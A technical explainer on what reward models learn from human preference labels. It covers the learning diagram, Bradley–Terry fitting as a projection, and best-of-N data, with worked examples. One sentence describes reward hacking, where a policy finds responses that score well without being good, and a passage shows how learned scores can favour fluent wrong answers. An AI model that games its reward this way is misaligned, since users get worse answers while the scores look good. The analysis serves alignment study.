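# What a reward model learns from human preference labels: the roles of the learning target and the hypothesis class

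## What are the parts of a learning problem, and what are they in a reward model?

A reward model is a function that assigns a single score to a prompt and a response. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then use its scores to train a second system, usually a large language model of the kind behind chat assistants. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because qualities such as tact, tone and harmlessness are hard to define, and most people can pick the better of two answers even though hardly anyone could write a formula for a helpful one.

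The comparisons alone do not determine what the reward model learns, because any finite set of them is compatible with many scoring functions. The learned function also depends on which functions the model can represent and how the training procedure selects among them. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how a program can infer a rule from examples, had names for these parts long before RLHF.

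### The learning diagram

In the first lecture of his machine-learning course at Caltech, Yaser Abu-Mostafa explains the parts of a learning problem with the example of a bank deciding whom to give credit. The input $x$ is an applicant's details. For example, one applicant is 23 years old, earns $30,000 a year, has spent one year at the same address and one year in the same job, and owes $15,000. The output $y$ is a verdict, good customer or bad customer. Abu-Mostafa assumes that there is an ideal approval formula $f$, called the unknown target function, which would give the right verdict for any applicant. The bank doesn't know $f$, but it has records of earlier customers, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$, which are the training examples.

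The bank supplies the remaining parts. It chooses a set of candidate formulas, called the hypothesis set or hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, such as every weighted sum of the applicant's figures combined with a cut-off. It also chooses a learning algorithm, which uses the examples to search $\mathcal{H}$ and returns one member, the final hypothesis $g$. The bank will apply this formula to new applicants in the hope that $g$ comes close to $f$. Abu-Mostafa calls the hypothesis set and the algorithm together the "learning model", which the designer can choose, unlike the target.

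A later version of the diagram, in Abu-Mostafa's fourth lecture, has two more parts. An error measure sets the penalty when $g(x)$ differs from $f(x)$. An input distribution $P(x)$ describes how often each kind of applicant turns up. In the diagram, the training inputs and the new cases on which $g$ has to perform both come from this distribution. A formula that does well on cases drawn from $P(x)$ may still do badly on applicants of a kind the bank rarely saw.

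Two customers with identical entries on the form can behave differently, one repaying and the other defaulting, and no function can return two outputs for one input. This problem matters a great deal for human preferences. Abu-Mostafa therefore replaces the target function with a target distribution $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each output given the input. If 80 of every 100 applicants with the same details are good customers, the target probability of a good customer given those details is 0.8. An ordinary function is the special case in which all the probability for each input falls on one output. He also warns against merging $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ into a single joint distribution, because the learner is trying to learn $P(y \mid x)$, whereas $P(x)$ only determines how much each input counts.

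The diagram's arrow from the target to the training examples assumes that the examples are samples of the target. For an ideal credit formula, this is true if the bank's records show how customers actually turned out. If the bank had recorded its loan officers' decisions instead, the algorithm would run just as before. But the target would now be the officers' habits, including their prejudices, because the target is whatever the examples are samples of, even if the bank calls it something else.

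### How developers train and use a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model already trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then draw two or more responses to each prompt and ask annotators which they prefer. They fit the reward model to these preference labels. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

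The reward model is a converted language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small "head" that turns the network's internal summary of the text into one number. In LLaMA 7B, an open language model, that summary consists of 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues. If the developers freeze the rest of the network and train only the head, the hypothesis class is the set of weighted sums of 4,096 fixed features. Usually they train the whole network, which makes the hypothesis class far larger.

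In the last stage the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(q,a)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(q,a)$ is the reward model's score for response $a$ to prompt $q$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's responses depart from those of a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy under strong pressure to score well may find responses that score highly without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Some methods, among them direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. They still rest on an implicit reward and on the same assumption about how scores produce choices.

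### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which its two authors published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its main title with the survey, starts from its original form. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by the first strength gives the form that reward models use. For a prompt $q$ and responses $a$ and $b$,

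$$P(a \succ b \mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{e^{r(q,a)}+e^{r(q,b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(q,a)-r(q,b))}}=\sigma\big(r(q,a)-r(q,b)\big),$$

where $a \succ b$ means that the annotator prefers $a$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose that $a$ scores 3 and $b$ scores 1. The gap is 2, the odds in favour of $a$ are $e^2$ to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model predicts that an annotator will choose $a$ about 88% of the time. Equal scores give 50%.

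Adding 100 to both scores makes them 103 and 101, but the gap is still 2 and the prediction is still 88%, because the extra factor $e^{100}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the scores are near 0 or near 100, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of the alternatives. Since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from one prompt to the next.

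To fit the scores, developers minimise the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator in fact made:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(q,a_{\text{chosen}})-r(q,a_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

When the gap between the scores is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a label that agrees with them and 2.13 for one that contradicts them. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite label. That probability is 0.12 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.88 when it contradicts them.

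The loss also works well with noisy targets. If annotators chose $a$ over $b$ in 75 of 100 comparisons, the average loss on this pair is lowest when $\sigma(\text{gap})=0.75$, which means a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The best score gap thus encodes the rate at which annotators choose $a$. The average loss at that gap is still about 0.56, because nobody can predict every individual choice in a 75–25 split.

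Preference data seldom look like independent draws, although the theory usually assumes they are. For InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, so one prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert reports that shuffling these pairs into the data as separate examples made the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned accidents of the sample. To prevent this, the developers weighted the pairs so that each prompt counted once.

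### The diagram with a reward model in it

With the pipeline in place, each part of the diagram has a counterpart.

| Part of the diagram | Credit approval | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | An applicant's details | A prompt and two responses, $(q,a,b)$ |
| Output $y$ | Good or bad customer | Preference label: the response that the annotator chose |
| Unknown target $P(y \mid x)$ | Chance that an applicant with these details is a good customer | Chance that the label favours $a$ over $b$ |
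| Input distribution $P(x)$ | How often each kind of applicant appears | Comparison distribution: how often each pair comes up for comparison |
| Training examples | Historical customer records | The set of labelled comparisons |
| Hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ | Candidate approval formulas | All scoring functions that the network can compute, with the Bradley–Terry formula turning their scores into probabilities |
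| Learning algorithm | The bank's search procedure | Gradient descent, starting from a pretrained language model |
| Error measure | Cost of a wrong verdict | Logistic loss |
| Final hypothesis $g$ | The formula the bank adopts | The trained reward model |

The labels compare pairs of responses, while a reward model scores responses one at a time. During training, the candidate fitted to the labels is therefore the pair function $\sigma(r(q,a)-r(q,b))$, and developers keep only $r$ afterward. Adding a constant to every score leaves the pair function unchanged, so the labels can't determine that constant. Using the difference between two scores also restricts $\mathcal{H}$, because some patterns of choice can't be expressed that way. If annotators tend to prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, no assignment of scores can reproduce those preferences.

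The input distribution causes more trouble in practice. In the credit example, past records and future applicants come from the same $P(x)$. With a reward model, the distribution may not stay the same, because the policy changes in response to the model's scores and begins to produce responses that were rare or absent when the annotators made their comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that accurate prediction on the original comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour on these new responses.

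Human comparisons are also no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and return 1 or 0, and Liu and colleagues cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a prominent example of training this way. They regard such checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a checker covers only what can be verified objectively and misses helpfulness, safety, tone and style. The other alternative is AI labels, where a capable language model reads the two responses and picks one. This costs much less, and the survey reports results close to those of human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, but a biased AI judge produces biased labels, so many systems keep some human supervision. Lambert, in a textbook printed in 2026, still finds that most preference tuning uses Bradley–Terry models, and notes that language models acting as judges tend to score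 below trained reward models on benchmarks of reward-model quality. In the diagram, AI labels change only the target, by replacing human judgement with a machine's. An automatic checker removes the need to learn a reward for the tasks it covers.

### Three meanings of "target"

The table gives the target as the chance of each label, but people who work on reward models often use "target" to mean something else. We can see the difference in a comparison that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a data set of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to verify. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

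The developers of an assistant might say that the target here is accuracy, perhaps with some credit for honest caution. They would be describing the intended reward function, the scores they want the reward model to give. The participant may have had other reasons. The reply that correctly named Ramaphosa was also longer and more polite, and a person who did not know the answer could have chosen it on those grounds alone. What an annotator values is distinct from what the designers intend, even when both favour the same response. The data set records only that the second answer won, which is one draw from the probability that a person in this situation would choose that answer from this pair.

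Only the label probability is sampled directly. Inferring the annotator's values from it requires an assumption about how values determine choices, such as the Bradley–Terry model. Much of the statistical literature assumes that true scores exist and studies how quickly a learner can recover them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) instead takes as its target the conditional preference distribution, the probability of preferring one response to another given the prompt. The comparison data define this distribution whether or not scores generated them.

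Preference labels can sometimes be used to recover information about the underlying values. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) assumes a reward that the learner never observes and considers pairs in which the winner is the best of $N$ sampled responses. When the losing response is independent of the winner, fitting the Bradley–Terry loss with unlimited data recovers a function that puts every pair in the same order as the hidden reward, but it does not recover the original scores. The result also depends on knowing how the pairs were produced.

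With many annotators, "what the annotator values" no longer refers to one thing. Liu and colleagues think the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate: an average across people, a separate function for each group or person, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement. No formula for how people choose can justify going from the annotators' values to the designers' intentions, because that step depends on whether the annotators wanted, and could recognise, what the designers had in mind.

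It is safest to use "target" only for the label probabilities and "intended reward function" for the other meaning, because the two are easy to confuse when a training run has a low error.

### Three kinds of error, and a gap outside them

Learning theory has a standard account of why a final hypothesis falls short of its target. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the shortfall into three parts. Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of a function $f$ on fresh examples from the distribution $P(x,y)$ that produced the data. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $f^*_{\mathcal H}$ the best one inside the hypothesis class, $f_n$ the member of the class with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the function that the algorithm returns when it stops. Then

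$$R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)=\big[R(f^*_{\mathcal H})-R(f^*)\big]+\big[R(f_n)-R(f^*_{\mathcal H})\big]+\big[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)\big].$$

The brackets, averaged over random training sets, are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error, in that order. Approximation error comes from a hypothesis class that does not contain the best predictor. Estimation error comes from a finite sample, which makes some functions look better than they are. Optimisation error comes from stopping the search before it reaches the best fit to the training data.

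A larger hypothesis class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which more examples bring down again. In the simplest bound that Bottou and Bousquet give, a class with $d$ adjustable parameters that enter linearly has an estimation error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ when learning from $n$ examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. They also argue that minimising the training loss very precisely has little benefit, because the training loss only approximates the expected loss. This is consistent with reward-model practice, in which, Lambert notes, developers most commonly go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

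Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, apply the same division to neural networks, with small changes. They call the estimation part "statistical error" and define optimisation error on the training sample instead of on fresh data. They measure error against the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. Their guarantees for all three errors together concern networks with a special parallel structure and a matching training method, a setup quite different from that of a fine-tuned language model. For reward models, the division is therefore more useful for distinguishing the causes of error than for calculating the error in advance.

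For a reward model trained with the logistic loss, the best possible predictor $f^*$ is the label probability, and the Bayes risk is the loss that remains because annotators' choices are not fully predictable, like the 0.56 in the earlier example. If all three errors were zero, the model would predict exactly how often each response wins and would have nothing more to learn from labels of this kind.

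Even then, it might not give the scores that the designers wanted. Suppose the designers want factual accuracy, but the annotators cannot check a technical claim and choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one in 70 of 100 comparisons. A learner with no approximation, estimation or optimisation error predicts a probability of 0.7 that the wrong answer is chosen. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it scores the wrong answer about 0.85 points higher than the right one, whereas the intended reward function scores it lower. An imperfect learner might start at 0.5, scoring the two answers equally. A larger network, more labels from the same annotators or longer training could each move its prediction towards 0.7, which would reduce its expected loss but make it score the wrong answer higher.

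The three errors do not measure the gap between the learning target and the intended reward function. Each is a difference in expected loss under $P(x,y)$, the distribution behind the data, and the intended reward function appears in none of them. If the designers changed their minds about what they want, all three errors would stay the same. One could define a different risk, using the labels that an ideal annotator with the designers' aims would give, and the gap would then appear as a fourth term. But nobody has a sample from such an annotator, so the ordinary training data cannot be used to estimate that term. Held-out comparisons do not help either, because they come from the same annotators and share the same target. Measuring the gap requires evidence about the intended rewards from outside the labels.

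## What function do the labels define?

Pukdee and colleagues define the label probability from the finished data set. Each record has a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Let $P(q,a,b)$ be the probability that a record picked at random has prompt $q$, winner $a$ and loser $b$.

### The preference distribution and the comparison distribution

The same two responses can appear in either order, with $a$ beating $b$ in some records and $b$ beating $a$ in others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that $a$ is the winner, once we know that the record contains these two responses:

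$$\omega(a \succ b \mid q)=\frac{P(q,a,b)}{P(q,a,b)+P(q,b,a)}.$$

This is the conditional preference distribution. The comparison distribution describes how often a pair comes up, whichever response wins:

$$\tilde P(q,\{a,b\})\;\propto\;P(q,a,b)+P(q,b,a).$$

Suppose a data set has 1,000 records, and $a$ beats $b$ in 60 of them and loses in 20. Then $\omega(a \succ b \mid q)$ is 60/80, or 0.75, and the pair makes up 8% of all comparisons. If the developers collected ten times as many labels on this pair, its share of the comparisons would rise, but the preference probability would stay at 0.75.

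For a pair that never appears in the data, the formula for $\omega$ gives 0/0, so the labels define no preference for it. The trained reward model's prediction for that pair comes from the hypothesis class and the training procedure.

The formula also has no term for an annotator. If developers take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, without anyone comparing them, $\omega$ is still defined for each pair that occurs, but it describes a difference between the two models rather than a human judgement.

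### When scores can reproduce the preferences

A reward model matches the preference distribution exactly if its scores satisfy $\omega(a \succ b \mid q)=\sigma(r(q,a)-r(q,b))$ for every pair in the data. It is easier to see what this requires after turning both sides into odds. The odds that $a$ beats $b$ are $P(q,a,b)/P(q,b,a)$, and $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^{t}$, so

$$\frac{P(q,a,b)}{P(q,b,a)}=\frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{e^{r(q,b)}}.$$

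The odds must therefore equal a number that depends only on $a$ divided by the corresponding number for $b$. Pukdee and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient. If some positive function $h$ satisfies $P(q,a,b)/P(q,b,a)=h(q,a)/h(q,b)$ for every compared pair, then $r=\log h$ reproduces every preference probability.

Preferences can fail this test even when the majorities are consistent. Suppose annotators compare three responses $u$, $v$ and $w$ to one prompt, and choose $u$ over $v$ 55% of the time, $v$ over $w$ 80% of the time, and $u$ over $w$ 55% of the time. The majorities all agree with the order $u$, $v$, $w$. The odds are 1.22 to 1 for $u$ over $v$ and 4 to 1 for $v$ over $w$. If scores existed, these odds would multiply, and annotators would choose $u$ over $w$ at 4.9 to 1, or about 83% of the time. They do so only 55% of the time, so no scores fit all three probabilities.

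Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the multiplication rule to a 1955 paper by Good, who derived the Bradley–Terry model from that rule. They also show that the model follows from Luce's 1959 axiom that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the condition for exact scores to exist under any pattern of comparisons. If a chain of comparisons connects all the responses to a prompt and every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, exact scores exist if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, the log odds around the loop from $u$ to $v$ to $w$ and back to $u$ add up to $0.20+1.39-0.20=1.39$, so no exact scores exist.

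If nobody had compared $u$ with $w$, there would be no loop. Scores could then match the other two probabilities exactly, and they would predict 83% for the missing comparison. A data set with only one pair of responses per prompt has no loops within any prompt, so it can't reveal this kind of failure.

Some evidence suggests that real votes fail the test. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, and found a circular component that was larger than sampling noise would explain and that no single score per model can represent. But these votes pool many prompts and voters, and pooling alone can produce circular patterns. The finding is therefore more direct evidence against a single score for each model than against a single score for each prompt-response pair.

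Passing the test would not show that the scores are the intended ones either. Xing points out that a systematic preference for a familiar format can satisfy the loop condition exactly, and the fitted scores then include that preference.

### Winners and losers drawn independently

There is one way of producing data that guarantees exact scores. For each prompt, the developers draw the winner from a distribution $p_+(\cdot \mid q)$ and, separately, the loser from another distribution $p_-(\cdot \mid q)$. The probability of a record is then a product, $P(q,a,b)=P(q)\,p_+(a \mid q)\,p_-(b \mid q)$, and the odds become

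$$\frac{P(q,a,b)}{P(q,b,a)}=\frac{p_+(a \mid q)\,p_-(b \mid q)}{p_+(b \mid q)\,p_-(a \mid q)}=\frac{p_+(a \mid q)/p_-(a \mid q)}{p_+(b \mid q)/p_-(b \mid q)}.$$

This has the required form, and the score can be read off, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(q,a)=\log\frac{p_+(a \mid q)}{p_-(a \mid q)}.$$

Suppose $a$ makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers for some prompt, while $b$ makes up 20% of the winners and 40% of the losers. Their scores are $\log 3$, about 1.10, and $\log 0.5$, about −0.69. The gap of 1.79 corresponds to odds of 6 to 1. This matches the data, in which $a$ beats $b$ in 12% of the records for this prompt ($0.3\times0.4$) and $b$ beats $a$ in 2% ($0.2\times0.1$).

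The score measures how much more common a response is among winners than among losers. If the winners come from a strong model and the losers from a weak one, any response that the strong model is much more likely to write than the weak one gets a high score. If the strong model also uses more bullet points, answers with bullet points will tend to score higher, whether or not readers find them useful.

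Pukdee and colleagues prove a partial converse. If scores can represent a preference distribution, then drawing winners and losers independently from some pair of distributions would give the same preferences. The losers can come from any distribution that covers all the responses, and the winners from that same distribution reweighted by $e^{r}$. The actual data need not have arisen this way.

Suppose that a prompt has only two responses, $a$ and $b$, that every record compares them, and that annotators choose $a$ 75% of the time. The correct score gap is $\log 3$, about 1.1. Response $a$ makes up 75% of the winners and 25% of the losers, and $b$ the reverse, so the log-ratio formula gives a gap of 2.2, twice the correct value. The formula fails because the winner determines the loser, so the two are not independent. Exact scores still exist in this case, so independence is sufficient for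 them but not necessary.

In some data sets, the winning response depends much more strongly on the losing one. A developer may produce the winner by correcting an error in the losing response, so each winner is paired only with its own first draft. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for such data. They also concede that independence is hard to test in data as high-dimensional as text.

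### Bradley–Terry training as a projection

When exact scores don't exist, developers fit the Bradley–Terry model anyway. To describe what they get, we need a measure of how far a predicted probability $s$ is from a true probability $p$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions is

$$D(p \,\|\, s)=p\log\frac{p}{s}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-s}.$$

The divergence is zero when $s=p$ and positive otherwise. It equals the average extra logistic loss from predicting $s$ when the true probability is $p$. If annotators choose $a$ over $b$ 75% of the time and a reward model scores the two equally, the divergence is 0.13, which is the average loss of a 50% prediction (0.69) minus the unavoidable loss (0.56).

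Pukdee and colleagues obtain their main result on training by sorting the records by pair. Within one pair, $a$ wins a share $\omega$ of the records, so the average loss there is $-\omega\log s-(1-\omega)\log(1-s)$, where $s=\sigma(r(q,a)-r(q,b))$. This expression is the unavoidable loss plus $D(\omega\,\|\,s)$. Averaging over all pairs, and leaving out records that compare a response with itself, gives

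$$\mathcal L(r)=\text{constant}+\mathbb E_{(q,\{a,b\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[D\big(\omega(a\succ b\mid q)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(q,a)-r(q,b))\big)\Big].$$

The constant does not depend on the scores, so with unlimited data, training amounts to finding the member of the hypothesis class whose predictions have the smallest average divergence from the preference distribution. Mathematicians call this member a projection. If the class contains exact scores, the smallest average divergence is zero, and the trained model reproduces $\omega$ on essentially every pair that the data compare.

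*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gave an earlier recovery result under a stronger assumption. If the annotator and the model share the same process for generating choices, the optimum is the annotator's implicit preference distribution over responses. Pukdee and colleagues don't assume any particular process for the annotator, but their conclusion is also weaker, because their theorem recovers only the choice probabilities in the data and nothing about the person who made the choices.

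The expectation in the formula is over $\tilde P$, so an error on a frequently compared pair counts more than the same error on a rare one. This makes no difference when exact scores exist, since every error can then be zero. Otherwise, some error is unavoidable, and the comparison distribution determines how it is spread across pairs.

We can see this with $u$, $v$ and $w$. Let each response have its own freely adjustable score. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a simple condition for each response $i$:

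$$\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde P(\{i,j\})\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde P(\{i,j\})\,\omega(i\succ j).$$

Each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Given how often each pair meets, the fitted scores therefore depend only on each response's total wins, not on which opponents it beat. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Bühlmann and Huber derived the Bradley–Terry model in 1963 from the requirement that win totals contain all the information about strengths.

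Suppose that annotators compare each pair 100 times. Response $u$ wins 55 times against $v$ and 55 times against $w$, a total of 110. Response $v$ wins 45 times against $u$ and 80 times against $w$, a total of 125. Now suppose that annotators compare $u$ with $v$ 1,000 times instead, with the same preference probabilities. Setting the score of $w$ to zero and solving the condition in each case gives the following scores.

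| Comparisons of $u$ with $v$ | Comparisons of each other pair | Score of $u$ | Score of $v$ | Score of $w$ | Predicted chance that $u$ beats $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0 | 54% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model ranks $v$ first, although a majority prefers $u$ to each of the other two. More labels in the same proportions would not correct the wrong order, but extra comparisons of $u$ with $v$ do, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. Xing constructs a three-item example with the same reversal of the majority preference.

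The target can also be independent of how often each pair is compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the scores as a least-squares fit to the log odds, with every pair weighted equally. For $u$, $v$ and $w$ this gives 0.66, 0.92 and 0. Equal weights are as much a choice as any other weights, and here they still put $v$ first, contrary to the majority.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on artificial data with 16 possible responses and known scores. They made a second data set by moving wins around loops of three responses, which kept each response's total wins but meant that no set of scores could fit the data exactly. The theory predicts that training on either data set should lead to the same scores. As the number of records grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from about 0.25 to about 0.10 on the original data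 and 0.07 on the altered data. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data but only to 6.6 points on the altered data. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it can't show how large the remaining error is in real preference data, because the researchers chose the size of the alteration and designed it to leave the best scores unchanged.

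### What best-of-N data define

Developers often create a preference pair by having a language model write $N$ responses to a prompt. A person, a reward model or another language model picks the best response as the winner, and one of the others becomes the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same three researchers, works out which function such data define. The paper assumes that the judge ranks responses by a hidden reward $r^*$ without error and that no two responses tie.

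The simplest case is one where the loser comes from a separate draw. Let $P_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$ be the probability that the language model writes $a$. Let $F(a)$ be the probability that a random response has a hidden reward no higher than that of $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The best of $N$ responses is $a$ exactly when all $N$ are no better than $a$ and at least one of them is $a$ itself. Hence

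$$P_{\text{BoN}}(a \mid q)=F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N.$$

Winner and loser are independent here, with $p_+=P_{\text{BoN}}$ and $p_-=P_{\text{base}}$, so the log-ratio formula applies:

$$r(q,a)=\log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(a \mid q)}{P_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)}+c(q).$$

To see that this keeps the order of the hidden rewards, note that $F(a)-F^-(a)=P_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$. Factoring $F^N-(F^-)^N$ and cancelling this difference leaves

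$$\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(a \mid q)}{P_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)}=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}F(a)^{N-1-j}F^-(a)^{j}.$$

A better response has a higher $F$ and a higher $F^-$, and so a higher sum. For $N=2$ the sum is just $F(a)+F^-(a)$.

If the judge ranks three equally likely responses $a$, $b$, $c$ from worst to best, their values of $F$ are 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| Response | $P_{\text{base}}$ | $P_{\text{BoN}}$, $N=2$ | Score, $N=2$ | $P_{\text{BoN}}$, $N=4$ | Score, $N=4$ |
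|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (worst) | 1/3 | 1/9 | −1.10 | 1/81 | −3.30 |
| $b$ | 1/3 | 3/9 | 0 | 15/81 | −0.59 |
| $c$ (best) | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.51 | 65/81 | 0.88 |

The ranking is correct in both cases, but the gaps do not measure how much better one response is than another. The hidden rewards could be 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 100, and the table would be identical, because $F$ depends only on the order of the responses and on how often the model writes each one. Raising $N$ from 2 to 4 increases the gap between $b$ and $c$ from 0.51 to 1.47, although neither response has changed. For large $N$, the gap between two responses grows roughly in proportion to $N$. A large $N$ also yields a narrower range of pairs, and both effects change how many labels a learner needs.

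The gap between $a$ and $c$ also depends on the sampling distribution. If the language model writes $b$ 80% of the time and $a$ and $c$ 10% of the time each, the gap at $N=2$ rises from 1.61 to 2.94, because more of the responses fall between them.

With $N=2$ and equal sampling, the fitted model predicts that $b$ beats $c$ in 37.5% of the records that contain both, although the judge never prefers $b$ to $c$. The records in which $b$ wins arise when $b$ was the better of the two candidates and the separate draw for the loser produced $c$. They look the same as the choices of an annotator who finds $b$ and $c$ nearly equal.

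The spacing of the scores also depends on how the developers choose losers. For a loser that is the worst of a separate batch of $N$ responses, the paper derives the score $\log(P_{\text{BoN}}/P_{\text{WoN}})$, where $P_{\text{WoN}}$ is the distribution of the worst of $N$ responses. For the three equally likely responses and $N=2$, the scores are −1.61, 0 and 1.61. The two gaps are equal, whereas with a random loser the lower gap was about twice the upper one.

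These gaps affect the policy. By a standard calculation, the policy that maximises expected score minus $\tau$ times the divergence penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$. If $\tau=1$, the reference policy is the model that wrote the candidates, and the reward is $\log(P_{\text{BoN}}/P_{\text{base}})$, then this policy is exactly $P_{\text{BoN}}$. One draw from it has the same distribution as the judge's pick from $N$ candidates. In the example, it produces $c$ with probability 56% if the developers used $N=2$, and 80% if they used $N=4$. The choice of $N$ during data collection therefore changes how far the policy moves, even when the hidden rewards and the penalty stay the same.

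### When the loser comes from the same batch

In practice, developers usually pick the loser from the $N-1$ responses that the judge passed over, rather than generating it separately. They either pick at random (best-versus-random) or ask for the worst (best-versus-worst), and they discard records in which the winner and loser are identical. With $N=2$, both methods are ordinary comparisons.

Winner and loser now depend on each other, because the loser belongs to the batch that the winner beat. With an error-free judge, the better response in a pair always wins, so the preference probability is always 0 or 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of exactly 1 only for an infinite score gap. The loss on such a pair is 0.13 when the gap is 2, 0.018 when it is 4 and 0.002 when it is 6, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite scores minimise it. Hamilton and colleagues cite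 a 1957 condition, due to Ford, that guarantees that finite scores minimise the loss. It requires that, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first at least once. The best response in a best-of-$N$ data set never loses, so the condition fails.

This is why *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* has no closed formula for these two methods. If the hypothesis class allows arbitrarily large scores, there is no best function, and if it limits them, the best function depends partly on the limits. Suppose developers use best-versus-random data with $N=4$ and the same three equally likely responses, and the class contains all scores between −1 and 1. The loss is lowest when $a$ is −1, $b$ is about −0.69 and $c$ is 1. If the class allows scores from −3 to 3, the loss is lowest at −3, about −0.53 and 3. This moves $b$ from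 16% to 41% of the way from $a$ to $c$, although the labels are the same in both cases and determine only the order.

If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, the preference probabilities can again fall strictly between 0 and 1, which makes finite scores possible. The gaps between scores then reflect how often the judge errs on each pair. This case is closer to most human data, but it falls outside the paper's assumptions.

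The paper relates the practical methods to the independent ones for large $N$. It considers convex hypothesis classes with bounded scores, where convex means that the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Within such a class, it compares the best function for best-versus-random data with the best function for data with an independent loser. The mean squared difference between their score gaps is at most a constant divided by $N-1$, mainly because records in which an independent loser is better than the winner become rare as $N$ grows. In the three-response example, the chance of drawing such a record falls from 18.5% with $N=2$ to 7% with $N=4$.

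For best-versus-worst data, the bound is a constant times $\rho^N$, where $\rho < 1$. With a large batch, both the practical method and its independent counterpart almost always pair the single best response with the single worst, and the chance of missing either one shrinks geometrically as the batch grows.

The bounds are much weaker for language models than they look. Heads with bounded weights, trained on frozen features, form a convex class, but fully trained networks generally do not. The constants are also very large. If scores must lie between −3 and 3, the squared difference between two gaps can't exceed 144, while the constant in the proof for best-versus-random data is at least 39,000. The bound is therefore uninformative until $N$ is above about 270, far more than the 16 candidates the paper uses in one of its experiments. The geometric rate for best-versus-worst data has a similar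 weakness. The proof takes $\rho$ to be at least one minus the probability of the single best response, and for long texts that probability is so close to zero that $\rho^N$ stays close to 1 at any practical $N$.

The closed formula is also difficult to use as a guide to large $N$, because its gaps grow with $N$ while the limits of the class stay fixed. In the three-response example, the formula puts $c$ above $a$ by 4.2 points at $N=4$ and by 8.7 at $N=8$, but scores between −3 and 3 allow a gap of at most 6. Once the gap exceeds 6, the log-ratio score is no longer in the class, and the limits have altered both functions compared in the theorem.

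## What does a single score mean when annotators disagree?

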